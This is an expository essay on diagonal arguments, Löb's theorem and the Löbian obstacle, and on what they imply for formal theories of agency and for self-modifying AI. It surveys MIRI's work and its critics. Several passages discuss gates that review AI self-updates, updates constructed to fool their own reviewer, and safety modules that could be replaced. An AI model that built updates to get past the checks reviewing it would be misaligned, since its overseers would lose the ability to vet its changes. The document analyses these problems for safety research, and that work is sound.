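# Self-referential impossibility results and the difficulty of a formal theory of agency

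## Agents that reason about themselves and the diagonal argument

A formal theory of agency is an attempt to state mathematically what an agent should believe and do, and what counts as an agent. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or, at a stretch, a thermostat. Economists and statisticians already have a large part of such a theory. Their ideal agent holds its beliefs as probabilities, revises them by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result as judged by its own goals.

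This works well for an agent that studies the world from outside. It runs into trouble when the agent is part of that world, because the agent must then get facts about its own reasoning right. Since the 1930s logicians have proved theorems about what a formal system can and cannot settle about itself, and several of these carry over to agents. Some people think the theorems reveal a fundamental limit on any theory of agency, while others think they show only that the first theories used the wrong mathematical tools.

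### What the theory is for

A formal theory of agency is meant to explain why intelligent systems work, and nobody expects to run it on a computer. Soares and Fallenstein compared its role to that of the chess game tree in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. The full tree of possible chess games is far too large to search, so chess programs use shortcuts. But explaining why a shortcut is good requires a definition of checkmate and the idea of a tree of moves. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar theory for intelligent systems in general, one that specifies exactly what problem a system should solve and then explains why a particular system can be expected to solve it.

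*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a more practical use for precise definitions of "goal" and "belief". With them, one could measure which goals and beliefs an AI system has, or find that it has none. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone with a harmless goal and a map that labels a highway as the customer's address. The drone is dangerous because of what it believes, and nobody can check for this danger without some notion of what its beliefs are.

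Because the theory describes an ideal, the objection that no real machine could carry out the computation weakens it only slightly, much less than a proof that the ideal contradicts itself.

### AIXI and the embedded agent

The most complete ideal so far is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends an action, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it begins with every environment that a program can simulate (strictly, every one whose probabilities a program can approach from below) and mixes them:

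ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν, with w(ν) roughly 2^(−K(ν)).

Here ν runs over the environments and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that produces ν, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes's rule after each percept. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture, considering all the ways the interaction might continue.

No program can carry out this calculation. AIXI is therefore a more powerful kind of object than any of the worlds it considers, which makes it a poor model of an agent inside a world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI, which Hutter invented, a Cartesian dualist and repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons. Nothing in the game can rewrite the player's brain,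 and the player doesn't need to think about that brain to win.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls its video-game player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who is playing real life. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she reasons about. She has no clean input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an exact model of it in her head. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, and she can change those parts. None of this is true of AIXI, so Emmy needs three kinds of reasoning that AIXI can skip.

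An agent must reason about itself, because what it does tomorrow is part of what happens tomorrow. Its model of itself also has to fit inside it, so the model can't be complete. Demski and Garrabrant mention a driver who plans the route to a new city but not each step on the pavement, and trusts a later self to work out the rest.

An embedded agent must reason about her successors, because she can improve herself by altering her own parts or build another machine to carry on her work. These are much the same for her, since her future self is another object in the environment. Demski's *Understanding Trust* argues that showing a system has a desirable property is therefore not enough for safety if the system may have reason to remove it, so we also need to know which properties last through self-modification.

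The agent must also reason about others as capable as she is, since a world larger than she is has room for them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the regress that follows: I predict your behavior while taking into account that you are predicting mine, which depends on my prediction of yours, and so on. AIXI fails here because no program can simulate a world that contains a second AIXI, even in the loose sense above, so that world is missing from the first AIXI's list of hypotheses. The theorems that guarantee successful learning assume that the true world is on the list.

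An obvious repair is to let AIXI treat its own actions as data to predict, just like its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. They tested it on one of the simplest possible environments, which returns each action as the next percept, and proved that for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match its action. It is unclear how serious this failure is. They chose the actions adversarially, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. They also proved that a technical correction to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. Still, treating actions as extra data is evidently not enough by itself to put the agent into its own model.

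### A program that does the opposite

The basic difficulty shows up in a much smaller setting. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Suppose also that somebody has written a predictor P, a program that takes the source code of any agent and always stops with an answer, 0 or 1, for what that agent will do. Now consider an agent D that follows these instructions:

1. Obtain your own source code.
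2. Run P on it.
3. If P answers 0, do 1. If P answers 1, do 0.

If P answers 0 for D, then D does 1, and if P answers 1, then D does 0. P always answers, so these are the only cases, and P is wrong in both. The argument makes no assumption about how P works or how fast its computer is, so a better predictor P′ is wrong about a different agent D′. More information about the agent doesn't help either. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) applies the same argument to a predictor that knows the agent's complete state.

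The diagonal argument proves only that every predictor gets at least one agent wrong. A predictor may still be right about every other agent anybody cares about.

A diagonal argument builds an object that does the opposite of whatever some procedure concludes about it. The name comes from a table that lists all programs down the side and their source codes along the top, with each cell showing what the program in that row does with the code in that column. The diagonal cells show what each program does with its own code. A program that reversed every entry on the diagonal would differ from each row in at least one cell, so it cannot be any of the rows. Georg Cantor used this method in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others, Kurt Gödel applied a related one to mathematical proof in 1931, and Alan Turing used it in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program,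 whether it will ever stop. Demski and Garrabrant give a version without computers, in which someone must draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see the map and intend to build the road so as to prove it wrong.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the argument to AI systems that propose changes to themselves. A program called a gate must accept or reject each proposed update. An update counts as an improvement if, on a fixed input, it outputs 1 where the present system outputs 0. They construct an update that runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts it, the update outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the update outputs 1 and is an improvement. Every such gate therefore makes at least one error. They also prove that no gate can meet the weaker requirement of finding one improvement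 among the proposals whenever there is one, because the program that generates the proposals can use the same construction. They acknowledge that the logic is classical, but add that updates built to exploit their own reviewer are a practical worry in machine learning and that this construction is the purest form of the problem.

### Why the program is legitimate

The first line of D's instructions looks suspicious because a program that contained a full copy of its own source code would seemingly have to be longer than itself. At this point in the argument, course slides from Harvey Mudd College raise the question of whether a machine may use its own description. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that it can, and *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) states informally that a program can have access to its own code.

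A program can store a recipe for its code instead of the code itself. An English example is the instruction "write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who follows it writes out the whole text, although the text doesn't contain a complete copy of itself.

Suppose all programs are numbered, and φₑ is the function that program number e computes. A computable procedure f that turns every program number into a program number is then a way of rewriting programs. By Kleene's recursion theorem, every such f has some e for which φₑ = φ_{f(e)}. In other words, however f rewrites programs, at least one program computes the same function as its rewritten version.

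Yanofsky gives a short proof in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*. For each number m, let s(m) be the number of the following program: run program m on the number m, and if that finishes with a result k, compute f(k) and run program f(k) on the input. This program can be written down mechanically for any given m, so s is computable. Let t be the number of a program that computes s. Program s(t) first runs program t on the number t, which yields s(t), and then runs program f(s(t)) on the input. Programs s(t) and f(s(t)) therefore compute the same function, so e = s(t) satisfies the theorem.

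Let f(e) be the number of the program "run P on e and output the opposite". The function f is computable whatever P does, because it only inserts e into a fixed template. By Kleene's theorem, there is a number d for which program d behaves like program f(d). Program d is the agent D, and it outputs the opposite of P's answer about program d. This works in any general-purpose programming language, without a special facility for self-inspection.

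### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on four premises about the agent and the prediction.

- The agent can represent itself: it can get hold of a full description of its own decision procedure.
- The prediction is definite: the predictor always returns one particular action, and does so in time.
- The prediction reaches the agent before it acts.
- The agent can act against the prediction.

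Kleene's theorem lets any agent that is a general-purpose program represent itself with almost no extra machinery. D needs this ability because it looks up the prediction about itself. An agent that hears the prediction from someone else could defy it without knowing anything about its own code.

The definiteness requirement excludes a predictor that runs forever or gives no answer, because D would then have no verdict to reverse. Moser and colleagues show that adding randomness to the predictor does not avoid the argument, at least for a gate that tosses coins and errs with probability at most one third. If such a gate always stops, an ordinary program can go through all its possible coin tosses, compute the likelier verdict, and so replace it with a gate that gives definite verdicts. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) applies the argument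 to a quantum experiment whose controller can act on the prediction, and traces the obstruction to self-reference, with no role for quantum indeterminacy.

The easiest premise to overlook is that the prediction reaches the agent. Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), points out that this sort of argument doesn't rule out Alice predicting Bob if she seals her prediction in an envelope that he opens only after he has acted. But this works only if Bob cannot carry out her procedure himself. D can run P, so hiding P's answer from D would be useless.

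An agent needs both the ability and the inclination to act against a prediction. According to Moser and colleagues, defying the prediction in their setting requires that the program can reach two outcomes, one of which scores strictly higher than the other. If every program scored the same, a gate that rejected everything would never make a mistake. Demski and Garrabrant note that when an agent has the ability but not the inclination, and would go along with any of several predictions, whoever announces the prediction gets to choose what the agent does.

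### Proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

An agent that wants to be certain about its own behavior may try to prove what it will do instead of predicting it. The standard setting for this is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers that covers addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA can also express statements about proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols that a number can encode, and the mechanical procedure for checking a proof can be defined in arithmetic.

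Levine distinguishes "PA ⊢ φ" from "□φ", which are easy to confuse here. "PA ⊢ φ" is a claim we make from outside PA that a PA proof of the sentence φ exists. "□φ", where □ is the provability predicate, is a sentence of arithmetic meaning that some number encodes a PA proof of φ, and PA can use this sentence inside its proofs.

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians generally take Peano arithmetic (PA) to be sound. PA can express its own soundness for a single sentence φ as □φ → φ, meaning that if φ is provable in PA, then φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves □φ → φ only if it also proves φ.

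**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ, so the implication never yields a new theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, and he showed that it is.

The derivation needs three facts about □:

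- If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

It also needs a self-referential sentence. The diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what Kleene's theorem does for programs, gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ", or in symbols, PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). The derivation within PA is then as follows.

1. □L → □(□L → φ), because L implies □L → φ and PA can prove that it does.
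2. □L → (□□L → □φ), by distributing □ over the arrow in line 1.
3. □L → □φ, because □L gives □□L.

So far φ could be anything. Now add the hypothesis of the theorem, that PA proves □φ → φ.

4. □L → φ, from line 3 and the hypothesis.
5. L, because line 4 is exactly what L amounts to.
6. □L, because PA has just proved L.
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

The proof of Löb's theorem follows the pattern of Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ" seems to prove any φ. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox, because a formal system does not automatically prove "if φ is provable, then φ". Löb's theorem shows that a system that does prove this for some φ also proves φ itself.

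Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, say 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 then says that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this sentence, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A different system may well prove that PA is consistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem does not rule out conclusive arguments of other kinds.

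The derivation used only the three facts about □ and the existence of L, so it does not depend on arithmetic. It also works when □ means "the agent believes", for any agent whose beliefs obey the same rules and who can form sentences like L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows how this affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Most logics of knowledge have the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true (□φ → φ for every φ), and by Löb's theorem the agent then knows everything, including contradictions. The usual logic of belief requires only that the agent never believe a contradiction, but even this weaker requirement leads to a contradiction. These logics underlie much of game theory, computer science and philosophy, and they cause no problems there as long as no agent in the model can form sentences about its own beliefs.

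LaVictoire (2015), in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, explains that the theorem comes up so often in work on agency because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that occurs when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Löb's theorem is also harder to avoid than D, because one can hope to build agents that never defy a prediction, but the sentence L used in the theorem exists no matter how cooperative the agent is.

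### Three results and three meanings of "hard"

Three results about agents come from these arguments. No program can correctly predict what every agent will do if agents can learn the prediction and act against it. In many games, agents that learn about one another and respond optimally behave in ways the others did not think possible, which is called the grain-of-truth problem. And an agent that acts only on proof cannot give blanket approval to a successor with the same proof system, because it would have to prove that system sound. Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), describes the outcome, known as the Löbian obstacle, as a line of successors that must each reason in a weaker system than the one before.

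People who conclude from such results that a formal theory of agency is intrinsically hard can mean different things. They may mean that it is impossible, in that no formalism has all the properties we want. A predictor that is right about every agent, including D, is impossible in this sense.

They may instead mean that it is possible only with some unavoidable loss. Moser and colleagues give an example of a loss. If the gate runs each of finitely many candidates for a limited number of steps, it can identify improvements without error, but "improvement" now means a better score within the time limit. They construct a chain of updates in which the limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. This particular loss may be avoidable, because a different restriction might sacrifice less.

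Or they may mean that a satisfactory formalism exists but is hard to find. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote a careful essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move in the game follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it using a tree of moves. Poe had lacked this idea, but no theorem had ruled out a chess-playing machine.

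Different kinds of evidence support these claims. An impossibility proof can show that a list of properties is contradictory. Showing that a sacrifice is unavoidable requires a further proof that no formalism can make do with a smaller one, and such proofs are rarer. When a theory is merely hard to find, there is no theorem to show it. The only evidence is that people have looked without finding the theory, and we would see much the same evidence if too few people had looked.

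## The view that the results mark a deep barrier

Some researchers, most of whom worked at MIRI or attended its workshops, think the self-reference theorems point to a problem that any theory of agency will have to solve, whatever mathematics it uses. They argue that nobody yet understands how an agent can reason well about itself, and that switching from proofs to probabilities won't be enough to fix this. They don't argue that a formal theory of agency is impossible.

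### The millionth successor

Benja Fallenstein made the most detailed argument for this view in 2013, when she was studying mathematical models of behavior at Bristol University and attending MIRI's workshops. Muehlhauser interviewed her about it in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), and she defended it in an online exchange with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford.

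Suppose an AI improves itself by building a successor, which builds another, and so on up to number 1,000,000. The designers can study the first AI in detail, but not the millionth, which number 999,999 designed using principles they don't understand. To trust it, they need a general argument that number 999,999 builds only safe successors because number 999,998, which built it, also builds only safe successors, and so on back to the first. The first AI needs the same argument, because it can't understand the later designs either.

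Suppose that the first AI acts only when it can prove that the outcome will be good, and that it is to build a second AI with the same rule. It can show that the second AI will act only on proof. But it must also prove that if the second AI has proved an action to be good, the action is good. This is the implication □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem the first AI can prove it only for actions that it can already prove to be good. It would have to check the second AI's actions one by one, which largely defeats the purpose of building something smarter.

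Fallenstein pointed out that Steinhardt relied on the blocked step himself. He had suggested that an AI could accept only modifications that came with a proof of safety, and he evidently thought such an AI would be safe. Fallenstein thought so too, and said that MIRI's work had started from the same proposal. She objected that the AI cannot reason about its successor in the way that people can reason about the AI.

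Steinhardt also objected that an AI can pick a successor that is easy to verify, so it hardly matters that no procedure can judge every possible program. Fallenstein agreed that undecidability was no great worry, but said the Löbian obstacle was a different problem, which arises even when the successor is almost identical to the original. Existing verification tools follow the exact steps of a program, for instance by showing that a loop must end because a counter decreases on each pass. She doubted that this would work for a program that builds another program, which then learns about the world and builds something else.

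### Why insist on proof?

Fallenstein wanted proofs because she expected billions of rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a probability p of corrupting the AI's goals, then the probability that n rewrites all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over a billion rewrites, a risk of one in a million each time leaves almost no chance of success. A risk of one in 100 billion gives about 99%, and this is the figure Fallenstein mentions as sufficient. Experiments can't establish such a low risk, because it depends on what an early rewrite will lead to after the AI has become superintelligent and spread beyond the Earth.

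Steinhardt had proposed using a martingale, a kind of random process that can make failures at different steps coincide instead of adding up. When Muehlhauser put this to Fallenstein, she accepted that it would allow slightly larger risks at some steps. But she thought that most steps would still need extreme confidence, and that machine-checked proof was the only known way to get it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gave a similar reason when he introduced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013). He argued that if the axioms are true, everything proved from them is true, so the risk of error does not grow with the number of proofs.

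This is a good argument for wanting proofs, but an agent could manage with much less certainty if it rewrote itself far fewer times, or had some way of noticing and undoing a bad rewrite. Fallenstein acknowledged that a proof would describe only the program on an ideal computer, and that engineers would need probabilistic reasoning to deal with real hardware.

Fallenstein was also modest about what the Löbian obstacle shows. She called the proof-based agent a "toy model" and saw a "decent chance" that the work would lead to something useful for realistic systems. She did not think ordinary human reasoning runs into the obstacle, but she thought it was too unreliable to guide repeated self-modification. To find where they disagreed, she asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain making billions of changes to itself. She expected it either to end up with different values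 or to stop early for lack of confidence, and said that a convincing case to the contrary would move her toward his position. Neither of them had anything close to a proof. Fallenstein could imagine a form of reasoning close to ordinary logic that escapes Löb's theorem, and she saw MIRI's research as a way to look for it.

### From proofs to probabilities

A realistic AI will be uncertain about nearly everything, so it will need to reason with probabilities. Fallenstein thought this was unlikely to remove the difficulty, because similar arguments also defeat simple ways of reasoning with probabilities. Steinhardt granted that many of the logical obstacles carry over to heuristic reasoning, but he pointed out that people still predict their own behavior fairly well. If heuristics face the same obstacles as proofs, he argued, then saying that people use heuristics doesn't explain how they do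 this.

*Embedded Agency* describes an obstacle that carries over. Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to give probability 1 to every logical truth. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can assign probabilities that fit all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic. An agent that runs on a computer must therefore have somewhat inconsistent beliefs. It could try to correct them by updating on each new theorem it proves, but Demski and Garrabrant report that its probabilities then swing back and forth instead of settling on reasonable values. This rules out the most direct way of combining logic with probability, but there may be a cleverer one, and Demski and Garrabrant mention logical induction as an early attempt.

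Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ran into the same gap. They found technical ways for proof-based agents to avoid the Löbian obstacle, which a later section describes, but said that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. They could extend their agents to deterministic environments that the agent does not fully know, but had only a very crude extension to probabilistic ones. They lacked a basic rule for how an agent that maximizes expected utility should decide whether to modify itself.

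One reason is that proof is monotonic, meaning that further information never turns a valid proof into an invalid one. A proof-based agent can therefore let an untrusted part of itself suggest actions along with proofs, and have a trusted part check them, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it or why. With probabilities, an action can look excellent on the evidence offered so far and terrible after one more fact, so the untrusted part could mislead the trusted part by choosing which evidence to offer.

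Yudkowsky saw a further problem for agents with limited computing power, which can't find the best possible action. Accepting any action that is good enough is too weak a standard, because a poor successor may also meet it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that a program should rewrite itself when it can prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, but Yudkowsky considered this rule underspecified.

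None of this is an impossibility result. Yudkowsky described these as open problems, and thought the paper was useful partly because it made them easier to state. He compared the paper to AIXI, whose precise definition had let critics say exactly what they disliked about it. Like Soares and Fallenstein a year later, he compared a formal theory of agency to an account of perfect chess. But he admitted that the comparison might not hold for self-modifying AI, and that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on Löb's theorem would help anyone build a safe system. People who could build such a system might resolve the difficulty as a side effect of other work.

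### Self-reference as part of agency

Demski and Garrabrant make a broader case than Fallenstein's because it doesn't depend on billions of rewrites or an agent that insists on proof. They think any agent in the world faces self-reference. Its map of the world is part of the world, so drawing a different map changes the world to be mapped. This causes trouble even if nobody builds a contrary program such as D. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who want to win and can predict each other better than chance are already in a situation like the liar paradox, the puzzle of whether "this sentence is untrue" is true.

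*Embedded Agency* treats the problem of trusting a successor as equally general, because an agent's future self counts as a successor too. Even an agent that only wants to carry out a long plan must trust the later self that will finish it. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't explain this trust well, because it assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Such an agent, if it knows its later self will act rationally, can already work out what that self will do. The interesting case is when the later self is smarter and the earlier self can't predict its choices.

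Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways an agent's trust in its future self can fail. The first is the Löbian obstacle, in which the agent becomes inconsistent because it trusts whatever its own reasoning produces. The second, which they call the procrastination paradox, can arise when the agent trusts its future self for no reason. It can stay consistent but put off a task forever because it can always do it later. The known results that avoid both failures cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

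The strongest wording in any work discussed here is in *Embedded Agency*, where Demski and Garrabrant write that paradoxes of self-reference make it "in a certain sense impossible" for an agent's model to reflect the world accurately. Their claim is about the accuracy of the model, however, and they go on to discuss ways around the paradoxes. Game theorists let players randomize. Reflective oracles extend this idea to agents that reason about one another, but those agents need unlimited computing power.

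Their other evidence is that people avoid a mistake that some formal agents make. Demski and Garrabrant describe simple proof-based agents that, offered a choice between five dollars and ten, take the five because Löb's theorem lets them prove something absurd about what would happen if they took the ten. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something we don't yet understand, though they say explicitly that they aren't predicting that future machines will make this mistake. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it also counts against a permanent barrier, because if people can handle the problem, some workable method exists, even if nobody has written it down.

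Demski gives another reason to expect that writing down a formal theory of agency will be laborious. To show that a desirable property will survive self-modification, one normally has to assume other things about the agent, and these must survive too or the argument fails after the first change. So one generally has to show that a whole design will preserve itself, rather than secure one property at a time.

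### MIRI's defense in 2016

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers. Several reviewers doubted that the work on reflection mattered. Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, replied to them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*.

One reviewer expected real agents to use heuristics, and logic only occasionally, and so doubted that a problem about proof systems would affect them. Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work very well either. He added that diagonal arguments aren't specific to logic. MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and he would happily have used a better one. He thought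 that designing heuristics that reason sensibly about themselves requires knowing what separates reliable kinds of self-reference from those that fail.

The point about approximation is weaker than it looks, because an approximation may work by giving up the property that made the ideal contradictory. A predictor that is allowed to answer "I don't know", for example, need never be wrong about the agent D. Soares is right that calling a method heuristic doesn't make it safe from diagonal arguments, but whether it is safe depends on the particular method.

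The same reviewer suggested easier ways around the problem. One was to add further axioms to the agent's proof system, each stating that the system before it can be trusted, so that the agent could approve a chain of successors of any chosen finite length. Another was to divide the agent into modules and let it improve some of them as long as they kept certain weak properties. Soares said that MIRI had tried a modular approach and it hadn't helped. Finite chains helped "in a sense", but MIRI had no plans to run agents that do arithmetic. Instead, it imagined designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for whatever it still didn't know how to do. It had found that the best available models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference. Soares called the individual paradoxes symptoms, often easy enough to treat one at a time, and said that MIRI was using them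 to learn about the underlying ailment.

This is a sensible way to do research, but it makes the claim of depth hard to refute, because any successful repair can count as treating a symptom. Soares didn't specify what a cure would look like, but he hoped MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as the institute built up a record of solving these problems or failing to.

Another reviewer thought that reflection was unlikely to be a serious issue for practical AI systems, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would not meet analogous problems. Soares agreed with most of this, noting that people more or less trust themselves most of the time, and he wanted to formalize that observation mathematically. In his opinion, the main disagreement was over two questions, neither of which Löb's theorem settles: how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a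 principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research could change what sort of AI came first.

### Three fields and one obstruction

Another argument for a deep barrier is that similar problems have appeared in several fields. Fallenstein listed Löb's theorem alongside Turing's halting problem, Cantor's proof about infinite sets, Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, and Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently powerful formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. Demski and Garrabrant add games such as rock-paper-scissors. Logicians studying proof, computability theorists studying programs, and game theorists studying rational players all encountered problems when the thing they were studying had to describe itself or its equals. This suggests that the problems come from self-reference rather than a poor choice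 of formalism, and that new formalisms are likely to have them too.

The objection is that these results are not separate discoveries. Cantor and Turing both used the diagonal method, and Yanofsky derives many of the classic results from a single scheme. Fallenstein called Löb's theorem one instance of a diagonal argument. If one proof technique works in three fields, that is one piece of evidence about the technique, and treating each field as separate evidence counts it three times.

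The objection does undermine counting the fields that have found the obstruction as evidence, but the argument doesn't really depend on that count. Yanofsky's scheme has so few ingredients that it probably applies to any formalism in which agents can describe themselves and act on the description, which is a good reason to expect the obstruction to return.

Problems with the same logical source can differ in how hard they are to get around. In rock-paper-scissors, the players escape the self-referential paradox by choosing their moves at random, and neither loses anything when the other does the same. A proof-based agent has no equally easy way to trust its successor, although its problem has the same source.

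## The view that the formalisms were badly chosen

Critics of this line of research accept the theorems but object to the models, especially the model of an agent that acts only on what it can prove and must prove its own reasoning sound before it can build a successor. No known agent works this way, so they expect a better model to remove most of the difficulty, or at least turn it into an ordinary research problem.

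### Steinhardt's two arguments

Steinhardt made his case in the comments on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (Muehlhauser, 2013). Muehlhauser had argued that easy theoretical discoveries often go unmade for decades. One of his examples was a recent result, which Paul Christiano had worked out with MIRI, on how a system could hold consistent probabilities about its own probabilities. MIRI valued the result as a possible way around Löb's theorem. Steinhardt found it interesting but oversold, because he doubted that Löb's theorem was an obstacle.

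Steinhardt first argued that people predict their own behavior despite the theorem, and he saw no reason why an AI should find this harder. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, replied that people often predict themselves badly, for example by misjudging how they will act in a different mood, and that they never have to predict the effects of rewriting their own minds. Steinhardt answered that people go on making correct predictions after incorrect ones, and that an agent that stopped working after one wrong prediction wouldn't last long anyway. If he is right, an agent needs a way to recover from mistakes about itself more than it needs a guarantee against them.

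His second argument came from program analysis, the study of programs that check other programs. By Rice's theorem, a relative of Turing's result, no program can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Yet analysis tools routinely prove useful facts, such as that a program never reads memory before allocating it. They can do this because they may return "unsure" instead of a yes with a proof or a no with a counterexample. If an AI's checker returns "unsure" about a proposed change, the AI can propose a different one.

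Steinhardt gave the example of an AI that runs a loop in which it chooses an action, updates its record of the world and computes its utility. Before replacing its method of choosing actions, the AI must show that from some step N onward the new method always gives higher utility than the old. This is probably undecidable for arbitrary replacements, but the AI can pick one that is easy to analyze. It can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces, and draw an arrow from one piece to another whenever any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. The diagram then includes every path the real program could take. If none of its paths leads to a bad outcome, the program is safe, and a computer can check this completely because the diagram is finite. However, the diagram also includes some paths the program couldn't take, so the AI will reject some changes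 that are safe.

A commenter who worked on programming languages objected that undecidability causes constant trouble in that field. Researchers cope by designing languages and methods that exclude the troublesome programs. The comment supports Steinhardt's main point, since it describes researchers getting around an impossibility result by choosing a better formalism. It also shows that the choice takes work. A later section covers whether an agent could make a similar choice for successors smarter than itself.

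### The missing example

Steinhardt objected most to how abstract the argument for studying Löb's theorem was. He wanted a concrete case in which the obstacle would trouble a realistic system, but every example he could think of from his own work on AI and verification suggested that it wouldn't. He was equally critical of MIRI's work on agents that decide what to do by proving things about one another. He found it unsurprising that new results came easily, since MIRI had invented this decision theory and nobody else used it. He compared the work to his high school hobby of making up mathematical objects and then studying them.

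Fallenstein replied that she could specify toy agents that reason by logic, know an exact description of their environment, and run into the obstacle. She couldn't specify a realistic self-rewriting AI that runs into it, because she couldn't specify any realistic AI. This was a fair answer in 2013, but it didn't meet Steinhardt's request.

Another participant supported the skeptics with an example in which an AI controls a robot arm in a box that contains baking ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. Suppose the AI can also rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto, and proposes to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. The module surely wouldn't have to veto the change, because the two routines give the same outputs and a checker can confirm it. The hard case is a proposal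 to replace the safety module itself with a smarter one, which would judge plans that the old module could never have evaluated.

Fallenstein's demand for proof also depended on her expectation of billions of rewrites. Christiano disputes that number in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital. Ten changes that each improve efficiency by 30% multiply it by more than 13, and by then the AI is so much better at design that its earlier work is obsolete. He therefore thinks the relevant number of changes is in the tens. If each of 30 changes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, there is a 97% chance that all go well. Small improvements are also the easiest to supervise, because the old version is almost as capable as the new one and can watch it work. Christiano's count assumes that the improved successor can be trusted to look after later changes,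 though that trust might rest on tests and supervision instead of proof.

### Starting with a bacterium

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, thinks MIRI chose its formalisms for too narrow a purpose. In *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021), he argues that MIRI mostly asked how to build an AI with certain guarantees, and only secondarily tried to understand agents in general. He himself asks whether an *E. coli* bacterium is an agent and, if so, what its goals and model of the world are. He says nobody who wanted to understand how a bacterium makes decisions would start with agents that search for proofs.

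*Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022), an interview, describes how bacteria find sugar. A bacterium swimming near a sugar cube has to work out from very noisy measurements whether it is getting closer. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar and lose them at a steady rate. The number of groups stays high while the sugar concentration is rising and low while it is falling, and returns to a baseline if the concentration holds steady. The bacterium keeps swimming when the trend is upward, and when it is downward it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to the sugar. Biologists say that the bacterium gathers information and makes decisions, but their mathematical models contain only chemical quantities that change over time. Nobody knows how to get from those quantities to what the bacterium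 wants or believes.

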